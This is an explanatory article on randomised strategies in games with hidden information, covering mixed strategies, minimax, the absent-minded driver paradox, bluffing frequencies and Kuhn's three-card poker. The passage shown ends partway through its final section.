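# Randomised play in games with hidden information, and when a gamble beats a certain win

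## What do hidden information, mixed strategies and risk mean in a game?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a player can use chance in two separate ways. One is to hide a decision. Someone who bets on a bad poker hand now and then, at moments picked at random, leaves opponents no pattern to learn. The other is to accept an uncertain result, as a football team does when it trails by a goal in the last minute and sends its goalkeeper up for a corner. The move will probably fail and may let in a second goal, but playing safe almost certainly loses. People call both gambling, but a player can have good reason for one without the other.

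Poker has been game theorists' favourite test case for most of a century. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, trace its study back to a 1938 book by the French mathematician Émile Borel and the 1944 book on game theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, both of which have a chapter on the game. Real poker is far too large to write out on a page, so theorists use miniature versions. One of these is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary.

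### A game with one hidden card

Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, borrows a card game from the economist Roger Myerson. Alice and Bob each put one point into a pot. Alice draws a card from a shuffled deck that is half red and half black, and looks at it without showing Bob. She then bets or passes. If she passes, she turns the card over, and she takes the pot if it is red or Bob takes it if it is black. If she bets, she adds a second point, and Bob can fold or call. If he folds, Alice takes the pot. If he calls, he adds a point too, and Alice turns the card over to settle who takes the pot by the same rule.

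The payoffs are the net gains. Alice ends up 1 point ahead or behind if she passes, 1 ahead if she bets and Bob folds, and 2 ahead or behind if she bets and he calls. Bob loses whatever she gains, so the game is zero-sum.

When Alice bets, Bob cannot tell whether her card is red or black. An information set is the collection of all positions that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move, so Bob has one information set containing two positions. Alice has two, "my card is red" and "my card is black", with one position in each. The available moves must be the same at every position in an information set, since otherwise Bob could work out the card's colour from the moves open to him.

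A game has hidden information, which textbooks call "imperfect" information, if at least one information set holds more than one position. Chess has no such sets. Simultaneous choices also count as hidden information. If two people each put a coin down under a hand, the order doesn't matter because neither can see what the other did. Endriss (2024), in *Game Theory 2024*, distinguishes imperfect information from *incomplete* information, which is doubt about the game itself, such as what the other player wants. Battleship has imperfect information because you do not know where the enemy ships are. When you haggle, you have incomplete information because you do not know the lowest price the seller would take.

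A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one definite move for every information set. To count a player's pure strategies, multiply together the number of moves at each of that player's information sets. Alice has 2 × 2 = 4 and Bob has 2. Each pairing has an expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If Alice bets only on red and Bob always calls, for example, she wins 2 half the time and loses 1 half the time, so her expected value is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. Slantchev's full set of results, as Alice's average gain per game, is this:

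| Alice's plan | Bob calls every bet | Bob folds to every bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on either colour | 0 | 1 |
| Bet on red, pass on black | ½ | 0 |
| Bet on black, pass on red | −½ | 1 |
| Pass on either colour | 0 | 0 |

Under this counting rule, the number of pure strategies grows quickly. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* analyses a game with three cards, in which each player holds one card and either may bet. Each player has six information sets, according to Farina's *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024), and two moves at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn also counts 64 for the second player, but only 27 for the first. The counts differ because a complete plan includes instructions even for situations that the plan itself rules out, such as how a player who never passes would answer a bet after passing. Kuhn merged the plans that differ only in these instructions.

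### Two ways to randomise

Suppose Alice wants to bet on every red card and on one black card in three. She can roll a die before the game and adopt the plan "bet on either colour" on a 1 or 2, and "bet on red, pass on black" otherwise. This is a mixed strategy, a random choice among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. Or she can wait until she sees the card, bet if it is red, and roll the die only if it is black. This is a behaviour strategy, which makes a separate random choice of move at each information set. Slantchev repeats an analogy from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a pure strategy is a book with one page of instructions per information set. A player with a mixed strategy picks a book at random from a library, while a player with a behaviour strategy has a single book whose pages prescribe random moves.

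Bob could not tell which method Alice was using, however long they played. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this holds for any finite game with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Every mixed strategy in such a game has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over outcomes whatever the other players do, and every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy. In Foo and Schipper's (2025) version of Kuhn's theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

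A behaviour strategy can be converted to a mixed strategy by multiplying probabilities. If Alice tosses a fair coin at each of her two information sets, each of her four plans gets probability ½ × ½ = ¼. In the other direction, only the plans that reach an information set count towards the probabilities there. In one of Slantchev's examples, a player chooses A or B, and after A may later have to choose L or R. The mixed strategy puts probability 0.5 on "A, then L", 0.1 on "B, with L unused" and 0.4 on "B, with R unused". L appears in 60% of the draws, but the equivalent behaviour strategy is to choose A half the time and then always choose L, because the only plan in the mix that reaches the second choice contains L.

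The translation is not one-to-one either. Alice could toss a single coin to decide whether to bet on both colours or on neither. Because she draws only one card per game, her play would look the same as if she used a separate coin for each colour.

Forgetting breaks the equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies in both directions, and Endriss gives a small one-player game for each. In the first, the player picks left or right twice and wins if the picks match, but has forgotten the first pick by the time of the second. A mixed strategy that draws "left both times" or "right both times" with equal probability always wins. No behaviour strategy can copy it, because separate coin tosses match only half the time. In the second game, the player wins by going left and then right, but forgets even whether a move has already taken place. Both moves therefore fall in the same information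 set, so every pure strategy makes the same move twice and loses, and mixing pure strategies doesn't help. A behaviour strategy that tosses a fair coin at each move wins a quarter of the time. Endriss points out that this kind of forgetting can naturally represent several agents who act for one player and can hardly communicate.

When players do remember, the theorem saves a lot of work. After discarding the plainly bad choices in his three-card game, Kuhn could describe the rest with three probabilities for the first player and two for the second, which he called "a striking simplification". The poker programs that Endriss describes also search for behaviour strategies.

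### Best response, equilibrium, value

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. If Bob calls every bet, Alice's best response is to bet only when she has red, which earns her ½ on average. If he folds to every bet, she should bet when she has black, and when she has red it makes no difference whether she bets.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a general version of the card game, with any stakes and any chance of a winning card. In their solution for the stakes above, Alice bets on every red card and, as a bluff, on a third of the black ones, while Bob folds to a third of her bets and calls the rest. The payoffs in the table show that this is an equilibrium. Against Bob's strategy, "bet on either colour" earns ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ and "bet on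 red, pass on black" earns ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 0 = ⅓, while Alice's other two plans earn 0. Against Alice's strategy, Bob loses ⅓ on average whether he calls or folds, so neither player can do better by switching.

That ⅓ is the value of the game, which is the expected result that each side of a zero-sum game can guarantee whatever the other does. Alice can guarantee herself an average of at least ⅓ of a point, and Bob can ensure that she averages no more. The game therefore favours Alice, although the deck is fair. The minimax theorem shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. Here, the value stays the same under at least one change of rules. In *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the game-theory software Gambit, a player who declines to bet loses the pot even with the winning card. This doesn't hurt Alice, because in equilibrium she always bets with a red card.

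Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the game's value against a best response. If Alice bets on everything, Bob can call everything and she averages 0, so her exploitability is ⅓. Betting only on red is just as exploitable, because Bob can fold to every bet and again hold her to 0. If Bob always calls, he lets Alice average ½ instead of ⅓, so his exploitability is ⅙. The equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero. Exploitability measures only the worst case, however. Against a Bob who always calls, betting only on red earns Alice ½, which is more than her equilibrium strategy would earn.

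Players with hidden cards do not always need to randomise. In a game from Northwestern University's *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, each player gets an ace or a king, the ante is 1 and the raise is 3. In the only equilibrium, both players use a pure strategy, putting money in with an ace and folding with a king. The first player loses ¼ per game on average because they have to fold first when both hold kings.

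### Risk

A player might have to choose between 1 point for certain and a 50% chance of 2 points (otherwise nothing). The gamble's expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as the certain point's. The two options differ in variance, the average squared distance of the results from their expected value, which is 0 for the certain point and ½ × (2 − 1)² + ½ × (0 − 1)² = 1 for the gamble.

Over a thousand rounds, the two plans would earn about the same. In a single round, the better plan depends on how many points the player needs to win the match. A player who needs 2 has to gamble, but gambling would be foolish for someone who needs only 1.

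The card game contains the same contrast. If Bob always calls, the strategies "bet on either colour" and "pass on either colour" both average 0, but a player who bets wins or loses 2 points each game (variance 4), while one who passes wins or loses only 1 (variance 1).

### Three things that are easy to confuse

Randomising a choice, taking a risk and spreading a stake all involve chance, but they are different things, and a player can do any one of them without the other two.

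*Randomising without risk.* Alice hides a coin in one hand. Bob may guess which hand or decline. He wins 1 point from her if he guesses correctly and loses 2 if he is wrong, and both get 0 if he declines. If Alice always uses her left hand, Bob will learn to guess left and win a point every time. If she picks each hand with equal probability, Bob loses half a point on average by guessing, so his best response is to decline. If he does, the result is certain to be 0, even though Alice chooses at random.

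A player can take risks without randomising. If Alice bets on every card and Bob calls every bet, Bob can predict all her moves, but her whole stake still depends on one card, which wins or loses her 2 points.

A player can spread bets without hiding information or randomising. Suppose a player with 2 points openly bets 1 on red and 1 on black, at even odds, before a card is turned over. One bet wins what the other loses, so the player finishes with 2 points whatever the card. Spreading usually reduces uncertainty without removing it. For example, replacing a 50% chance of 2 points with two independent 50% chances of 1 point keeps the average at 1 but lowers the variance from 1 to ½.

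The easiest mistake is probably to confuse randomising with spreading, because both involve fractions. When Alice randomises, she bets a full point on a third of her black cards, and those bets look just like her bets on red cards. If she spread her bets instead, staking a third of a point on every black card and a full point on every red one, Bob could tell the card's colour from the size of the bet.

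## Why would a good player leave a move to chance?

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each hide a penny under a hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover them at the same time. Alice wins a point from Bob if the pennies match, and he wins one from her if they differ. Bob can beat any choice Alice makes if he guesses it. If she tosses her penny instead, he can't predict how it will land, so she matches him half the time and averages 0 points whatever he does. Bob can protect himself the same way, so the value of the game is 0.

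Finding the right probabilities takes some algebra once the payoffs are uneven. Suppose that two heads pay Alice 2 points instead of 1, and nothing else changes. Her gains are then:

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows heads | 2 | −1 |
| Alice shows tails | −1 | 1 |

The change favours Alice, but she can't profit from it by always showing the same side. If she always shows heads, Bob shows tails, and if she always shows tails, he shows heads. She loses 1 either way, so −1 is the most that any pure strategy can guarantee her.

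If she shows heads with probability p, she averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 when Bob shows heads and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p when he shows tails. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so her worst-case average is highest where the two are equal. That gives 3p − 1 = 1 − 2p, or p = 2/5. She then averages 2/5 × 2 − 3/5 × 1 = 1/5 against heads and −2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 1 = 1/5 against tails. If Bob mixes heads and tails, her average is a weighted average of these two results, so it is also 1/5.

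Bob can stop her from averaging more than 1/5. If he shows heads with probability 2/5, then by the same calculation she averages 1/5 whichever side of her coin she shows. The value of the game is therefore 1/5.

Oddly, the bigger prize for heads makes Alice show heads less often, 2/5 of the time instead of half. If she kept tossing a fair coin, Bob would show tails every time to avoid paying the 2, and she would average 0. She has to show tails more often so that Bob loses on average when he shows tails.

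### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), proved that something like this is possible in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write g(i, j) for Alice's gain when she plays her pure strategy number i and Bob plays his number j. Let x and y be the lists of probabilities with which they choose. Her expected gain h(x, y) is the sum of g(i, j) × xᵢ × yⱼ over all pairs of strategies, and the minimax theorem states that

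max over x of (min over y of h(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of h(x, y)).

On the left side of the equation, Alice fixes her probabilities first and Bob replies knowing what they are. On the right, the order is reversed. Alice can't do worse by replying than by going first, so the right side is never smaller than the left. With pure strategies it can be much larger. In the uneven game, Alice gets −1 if she has to commit to a side of the coin first, and at least 1 if Bob does. When both players can mix, the two sides are equal, and in this game both are 1/5.

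So Alice can tell Bob that she will show heads two times in five without doing any worse, as long as she hides the result of each draw. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, says that von Neumann pictured the player drawing a number from an urn that holds the numbers in the chosen proportions. If Bob could see the number, he would always show the opposite side, and Alice would lose a point each time.

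Kjeldsen notes that critics have called this guarantee too defensive. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Alice's mixture still earns her only 1/5 on average, while always showing heads would earn her 1/2.

### A card game in 1713

An English amateur in Paris named Waldegrave worked out a mixed strategy more than two centuries before von Neumann's proof. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, trace this through letters between Waldegrave's friend Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French aristocrat who wrote an early book on probability, and the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Historians had never agreed on which Waldegrave he was until Bellhouse and Fillion compared signatures and settled on Francis.

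In the card game Le Her, Pierre deals one card to Paul and one to himself. Paul may make Pierre swap cards with him, unless Pierre has a king. Pierre may then exchange the card he now holds for one from the deck, but he must keep the old card if the new one is a king. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties. Obviously one gets rid of low cards and keeps high ones. The difficult cases are a seven for Paul and an eight for Pierre. Out of 5,525, Paul's chances of winning are:

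| | Pierre exchanges an eight | Pierre keeps an eight |
|---|---|---|
| Paul swaps a seven | 2,828 | 2,838 |
| Paul keeps a seven | 2,834 | 2,828 |

This is matching pennies with awkward numbers. Pierre wants to do the same as Paul, and Paul wants to do the opposite of Pierre.

Bernoulli thought at first that Paul should always swap the seven. He wrote that if Paul couldn't decide, he might draw a black or white token from a bag, but the bag would have to hold equal numbers of each, since unequal numbers would mean that Paul leaned one way. Waldegrave saw that the numbers should be unequal. In a letter that Montmort passed on to Bernoulli in November 1713, he gave Paul three tokens for swapping and five for keeping. Paul's chance of winning is then 2,831¾ in 5,525 whatever Pierre does, instead of the 2,828 that either fixed rule guarantees. Pierre can limit Paul to exactly that chance with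 five tokens for swapping his eight and three for keeping it.

The improvement is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but Montmort and Bernoulli argued about it until 1715. Montmort accepted the arithmetic but denied that anyone had solved the game. He said he would recommend three to five in print, but would privately advise Paul differently if Paul were facing an ordinary player. Bellhouse and Fillion conclude that Bernoulli took a solution to mean the best guarantee, while Montmort wanted the best play against an opponent who might be weak. In hindsight, I think both were right, because the three-to-five rule gives up what Paul could have gained from a weak Pierre's mistakes.

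Émile Borel took up the theory of games again in the early 1920s but could not prove the general theorem. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet still argued that Borel was the theory's true founder. Von Neumann maintained that he had worked independently, and Kjeldsen thinks the dates support him. Von Neumann presented his results in Göttingen in December 1926 but did not send a note to the Paris Academy until the spring of 1928, when his paper was in proof and someone had told him about Borel's work.

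### Why keep to the probabilities?

When Bob shows heads 2/5 of the time, Alice averages 1/5 whether she shows heads or tails. She would therefore do just as well by showing heads every time, or by mixing heads and tails in any other proportion.

In every mixed equilibrium, all the moves in a player's mixture must earn the same against the opponent's strategy, and no move outside it can earn more. If one move in the mixture earned more than another, the player would drop the worse one. This indifference principle is the usual way to solve small games by hand, because each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. It also means that, against an equilibrium opponent, Alice has no reason of her own to prefer 2/5 to any other probability.

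The simplest reason is that Bob may adapt to how Alice plays. If she starts choosing by a fair coin and he notices, he can show tails every time, and her average falls from 1/5 to 0. If she always plays heads, it falls to −1. The probabilities that give her 1/5 protect her against a best response. This reason is convincing when the two play often, or when Bob knows how Alice thinks. It is less convincing if they are strangers who will play only once, because Bob then has no record of her habits.

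For a single game, it may be more natural to treat the 2/5 as Bob's belief. Alice might choose heads for a definite reason, such as a superstition. If Bob doesn't know the reason and puts the chance of heads at 2/5, both his moves look equally good to him. The 2/5 could also describe a population in which two people in five always show heads and the rest always show tails, and Bob doesn't know which kind he has met. Under either reading, the equilibrium makes sense without anyone randomising, but Alice can no longer use it to decide how to play.

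The economist John Harsanyi found a way to derive the probabilities from definite choices. His 1973 purification theorem assumes that nobody knows exactly how much an opponent likes each move. Suppose Alice gets a small private bonus for showing heads, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 points. She knows its size, but Bob knows only the range. Bob gets the same kind of private bonus for showing heads himself.

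Each of them now has a strictly better move almost every time. In equilibrium, Alice shows heads if her bonus is above about 0.019, and Bob shows heads if his is above about 0.021. Neither randomises, but to Bob, Alice shows heads with probability 0.404, and to Alice, Bob does so with probability 0.396. As the range of the bonuses shrinks towards zero, both probabilities approach 2/5.

Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria arise in this way in all but exceptional games, provided that the players' private differences are independent. The exceptions include equilibria that use a move which is never better than some other move and sometimes worse. The theorem explains how a player could end up mixing in the right proportions without trying to. Secrecy is still necessary, because Alice's bonus determines her move in place of the die, and Bob would win every time if he could read her mood.

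### Does randomness help when nobody is trying to predict you?

In two 2008 blog posts, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that randomness is useless in principle without an opponent like Bob. *Worse Than Random* (2008) gives the example of a lock with four steps and 20 numbers, which has 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 for ever will probably never open it. Random guessing does much better, taking 160,000 tries on average. Trying the combinations in order takes only about 80,000 on average, because it never repeats one that has failed. Yudkowsky claims more generally that anyone who knows enough to see why random choices would beat a bad method can use that knowledge to design a better method without them.

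A plan that involves chance is a mixture of definite plans, and its expected result is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of the definite plans must be at least as good. The same arithmetic made Alice indifferent between heads and tails. If Bob never reacts to how she plays, she has no need to leave a move to chance.

Yudkowsky then addressed an apparent counterexample in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n "experts", which may be programs. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm gives the answer with more weight behind it, then halves the weight of each expert that was wrong. When the algorithm errs, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most ¾ of its previous value. After M errors, the total is at most n × (¾)ᴹ. If the best expert has made m errors, its weight is (½)ᵐ,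 which can't exceed the total, so M is at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

A randomised version answers yes with a probability equal to the share of the total weight that the experts who say yes hold. A similar proof shows that its expected number of errors is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, where n is the number of experts and m is the number of errors the best expert makes. With 16 experts, the best of which errs 10 times, the limit is about 34 errors for the plain version and 19 expected errors for the randomised one.

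Yudkowsky replied that the 19 is only a lower maximum for the number of errors. The plain version does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong side. It then errs every time, whereas the randomised version errs only about half the time, as lecture notes from Princeton University explain. But a long run of such cases would require an adversary who knew all the weights and chose questions to cause errors. If the adversary also had a copy of the random numbers, the lower maximum would no longer hold, so the proof assumes that the adversary can read everything except those numbers. Yudkowsky predicted that the plain version would do better on ordinary problems, as long as some of the experts are right more than half the time. A reader who simulated independent experts did find that the randomised version made more errors on average.

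The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He agreed that randomness never helps on average if you know how likely each input is, but he was interested in guarantees that hold for every input, where it can help enormously. Suppose exactly a quarter of a string's n bits are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and you have to find out which. Checking the bits in a fixed order takes n/4 + 1 looks in the worst case, or 250,001 for a million bits, because the first n/4 may all be zeros. Checking bits at random finds a one with probability ¼ each time, so it takes four looks on average, whatever the string.

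Yudkowsky thought the name "worst case" was misleading, since the analysis in effect assumes a superintelligent enemy who can't see your random bits. Aaronson replied that nobody needs to believe in the enemy. A programmer who doesn't know which inputs will turn up, and doesn't want to pretend to know, can still have a guarantee.

Sorting a list is a practical example. Quicksort picks one item, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, it is very slow on lists that are already sorted, which are common. Picking at random avoids this problem. In the discussion of *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky said that someone who knows which positions are bad should exclude them, and other readers pointed out that picking the median of three items works well in practice.

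The two sides, then, hardly disagree about the mathematics. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds once every input has a probability, but someone writing a sorting routine for strangers doesn't have those probabilities. Working them out might take more computation than making the random choices. Yudkowsky allows for this with a large exception for the amount of computation required.

Another reader pointed out that randomising can help even when worst cases aren't the concern. If several identical programs are looking for the same thing, can't communicate, and follow the same definite plan, they all search the same places. Suppose one of a hundred boxes holds a prize, and two programs may open one box each. With a definite plan they find the prize 1% of the time, because they open the same box. If each picks at random, they find it 1.99% of the time. Nobody is trying to predict anybody, and the averaging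 proof doesn't apply, because one set of instructions runs twice with a separate draw each time. Giving the programs different numbers would be slightly better, but they have no way to tell themselves apart.

### The absent-minded driver

A single forgetful person can be in the same position as those programs. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning the way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Passing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and on reaching one the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one.

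A driver who always leaves the highway earns 0, and one who always drives on is certain to earn 1. Only a driver who makes a new random draw at each choice can succeed, as in Endriss's game of going left and then right.

If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of reaching home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending up at the motel is p². The expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². A fair coin gives 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, where the driver gets home with probability 2/9, sleeps at the motel with probability 4/9 and takes the wrong exit with probability 1/3. The average payoff is then 2/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 1 = 4/3, which is more than the certain 1 from always continuing.

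Piccione and Rubinstein prove that only this kind of forgetting, in which a player can pass through the same information set twice in one play, can make randomising strictly better in a one-person problem. They credit the result to the mathematician J. R. Isbell, who published it in 1957. Other kinds of forgetting can lower a player's payoff, but some pure strategy always does at least as well as randomising. Even the driver would do better with memory than with chance. A driver who could leave a mark at the first exit would get home every time and earn 4, but the problem rules out such aids.

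The plan that looked best in the bar looks different on the road, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox. Over many trips with p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit it seems reasonable to put the chance that it is the first at 3/5. If the driver then reconsiders p, assuming the new value will apply at this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The driver would therefore like to change the plan, despite wanting the same things as before and having learned nothing that wasn't certain in the bar.

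Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the present exit, and should treat the choice at the other exit as fixed. With that choice fixed at p = 2/3, leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its average value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent, as Alice was, and has no reason to abandon the plan.

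In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein found that most of the published replies arrived at the same strategy by different routes, but they were not persuaded that any one route was the correct one. They asked why the driver should assume that a change of mind at one exit has no bearing on what will happen at the next, if the circumstances are identical. The economist Barton Lipman described an approach in which the driver expects to repeat the new choice. On that assumption, the only strategy that survives reconsideration is to leave with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, it averages 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3 but more than the payoff from the motel.

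## How often should a player bluff?

To bluff is to bet with a hand that will lose if the opponent calls. The right frequency is easiest to work out for the last bet of a poker hand, when no more cards will come. Suppose Alice holds either the best possible hand or a worthless one. Bob doesn't know which, and his own hand beats only the worthless one. The pot contains P. Alice can bet B or check, which means passing without a bet. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot.

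### Two formulas for the last bet

Alice bets whenever she has the best hand, since a bet wins at least as much as a check. Let q be the proportion of her bets that are bluffs. It is convenient to treat the money in the pot as belonging to nobody, so that Bob gets 0 if he folds. If he calls, he wins P + B from a bluff and loses B to a strong hand. His average is q(P + B) − (1 − q)B, which is 0 when

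q = B/(P + 2B).

With the worthless hand, Alice gets 0 by checking. If she bluffs and Bob calls with probability r, she wins P when he folds and loses B when he calls. Her average is (1 − r)P − rB, which is 0 when

r = P/(P + B).

The indifference principle implies that both averages are 0 in equilibrium. If Alice bluffed more often than she does in equilibrium, Bob would call every bet, and she would do better to stop bluffing. But if she stopped, he would fold to every bet, and she would do better to bluff with every weak hand.

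For a pot-sized bet, B equals P, so a third of Alice's bets should be bluffs and Bob should call half the time. For a half-pot bet, bluffs should make up ½P/(P + P) = 1/4 of her bets, and Bob should call with probability P/(1½P) = 2/3.

| Size of the bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often Bob calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the pot | 1/6 | 4/5 |
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
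| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

In the equilibrium of the game with red and black cards, a quarter of Alice's bets were bluffs and Bob called two-thirds of her bets, as in the half-pot row.

A player should bluff more often with bigger bets because they give Bob worse odds on a call. Card Player, a poker magazine, prints a similar table and concludes that players should seldom bluff on the last round of limit poker, where the rules keep bets small.

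B/(P + 2B), the share of bets that should be bluffs, is easy to confuse with B/(P + B), the number of bluffs for each strong bet. *PokerSkill* (2026) supplies a poker-playing language model with written advice that gives B/(P + B) as the share of hands that should be bluffs. For a pot-sized bet, that would make half the bets bluffs. An opponent who always called would then win 2P half the time and lose P the other half, for an average profit of half the pot.

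How often Alice should bet a worthless hand also depends on how often she has a strong one. If she has a strong hand with probability w, she should bet a worthless hand with probability w/(1 − w) × B/(P + B). *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (Friedman, 1971) gives the example of a pot-sized bet by a player who has the winning hand a quarter of the time. This player should bluff with 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the losing hands.

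When w is large, the formula gives a probability above 1. For a pot-sized bet, this happens once Alice has the best hand more than two-thirds of the time. She then has too few worthless hands for a third of her bets to be bluffs. Ferguson and Ferguson show that she should bet every hand and Bob should always fold, although he knows that some of her bets are bluffs.

Real hands also have more than two possible strengths. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, tested the calling formula on 100,000 small games with ten cards and pot-sized bets, giving each player random probabilities of holding each card. For bets of that size, the formula gives a calling frequency of 50%. The equilibrium frequency typically differed from this by about eight percentage points, and a player who tended to hold the worse cards called less often.

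Their simplest correction uses the chance q that the bettor has the better card, counting a tie as half. The caller should call with probability P/(P + B) − q/2 + ¼, capped at P/(P + B). For example, if q is 0.7 and the bettor bets the pot, this probability is 0.5 − 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.4. On a larger set of games with three bet sizes, the correction reduced the typical error from about nine percentage points to under six.

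Alice can bluff far more often when another bet is still to come. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a game with two pot-sized bets, the second of which is possible only if Bob calls the first. If Alice has the best hand at most 4/9 of the time, she makes the first bet with five worthless hands for every four strong ones. If Bob calls, she gives up with three of the five and bluffs again with the other two, so one in three of her final bets is again a bluff. Bob can't profit from the many early bluffs because calling the first bet exposes him to the second. He calls each bet half the time.

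### Kuhn's three-card poker

Both players can bluff in Kuhn's game, whereas only Alice can in the games above. Alice and Bob ante 1 each and draw one card each from a jack, a queen and a king. Alice checks or bets 1. If she bets, Bob calls or folds. If she checks, Bob checks or bets 1. If both check, the higher card wins. If Bob bets, Alice calls or folds. Payoffs below are net gains, so a player who folds loses 1, and the player with the lower card loses 2 after a call.

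Most of the decisions are easy. Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. Betting a queen is pointless because the jack will fold and the king will call, so Alice checks it, and so does Bob after her check. If Bob has the king and Alice checks, he bets, since he will get no other chance. Five probabilities remain:

- Alice bets a jack with probability a.
- Alice bets a king with probability k.
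- Alice checks a queen, and calls with it with probability c if Bob bets.
- Bob bets a jack with probability b after Alice checks.
- Bob calls a bet with a queen with probability d.

Bob has to call with a queen just often enough that Alice does equally well by betting or checking a jack. If she checks, she always loses 1. If she bets, Bob is equally likely to have a king, which costs her 2, or a queen, which costs her 2 if he calls (with probability d) and earns her 1 if he folds. Her average from betting is ½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3d) = −½ − 1½d, which equals −1 when **d = 1/3**.

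Alice's bets have to leave Bob indifferent between calling and folding when he holds the queen. She is equally likely to hold a jack or a king, so her bets come from jacks and kings in the ratio a to k. Bob loses 1 if he folds. If he calls, he wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. Calling and folding have the same expected result when 2a − 2k = −(a + k), or **k = 3a**. Because k can't exceed 1, a can't exceed 1/3.

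The same calculation gives Bob's bluffing frequency. After Alice checks, Bob bets with every king and a proportion b of his jacks. If Alice holds a queen, she is indifferent between calling and folding when 2b − 2 = −(b + 1), so **b = 1/3**.

Alice's calls with the queen are the hardest to work out because they depend on how often she bets her kings. When Bob holds a jack and Alice checks, she has a queen or a king in the ratio 1 to 1 − 3a. Bob loses 1 to either card if he checks. If he bets, he loses 2 to the king and averages 1 − 3c against the queen. He is indifferent when (1 − 3c) − 2(1 − 3a) = −1 − (1 − 3a), which simplifies to **c = a + 1/3**.

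The conditions don't fix a, so Alice can choose any value from 0 to 1/3, because with a king she wins the same amount on average whether she bets or checks. If she bets, an opponent with a jack folds and she wins 1. An opponent with a queen calls a third of the time, and she wins 2 if called and 1 otherwise. If she checks, she wins 1 against a queen. An opponent with a jack bluffs a third of the time, and she wins 2 if he bluffs and 1 otherwise. Either way, her average win is 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 7/6.

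Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, checked that there are no other equilibria. Each of the five probabilities can be zero, one or a value in between, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They ruled out all but three, which correspond to a = 0, a = 1/3 and the values of a between them.

To find the value of the game, average Alice's results over her three cards. The jack loses 1 and the king wins 7/6. With a queen, calling and folding are equally good, so suppose she folds to every bet. She then loses 1 to a king. Against a jack, she loses 1 when Bob bluffs and wins 1 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. The queen therefore averages ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1/3 = −1/3. The value to Alice is

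⅓ × (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) = −1/18.

Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to her having to act first, and a simpler game in Billingham's *Bluffing and exploitation* supports him. It has the same antes and three cards, but only one player can bet, and that player wins 1/18 per game on average. Kuhn's game is equivalent when a = 0, because Alice then always checks and only Bob bets. Alice also averages −1/18 at every other permitted value of a, so the right to bet first gains her nothing.

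The general formulas give the same numbers. With a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, one bet in four should be a bluff. Alice bets one jack for every three kings, and Bob bets a third of his jacks and all of his kings, so a quarter of each player's bets are bluffs.

The opponent should call two bluffs in three. Bob calls with a queen one time in three and with a king every time. When Alice bluffs with a jack, Bob is equally likely to hold a queen or a king, so he calls with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3. When Bob bluffs, Alice has a queen or a king, and she calls with probability (a + 1/3 + 1 − 3a)/(2 − 3a), which is 2/3 for every value of a.

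### Who pays for a bluff?

Alice loses 1 on average with a jack whether she bluffs or checks. She bluffs because this affects how Bob responds to her strong hands.

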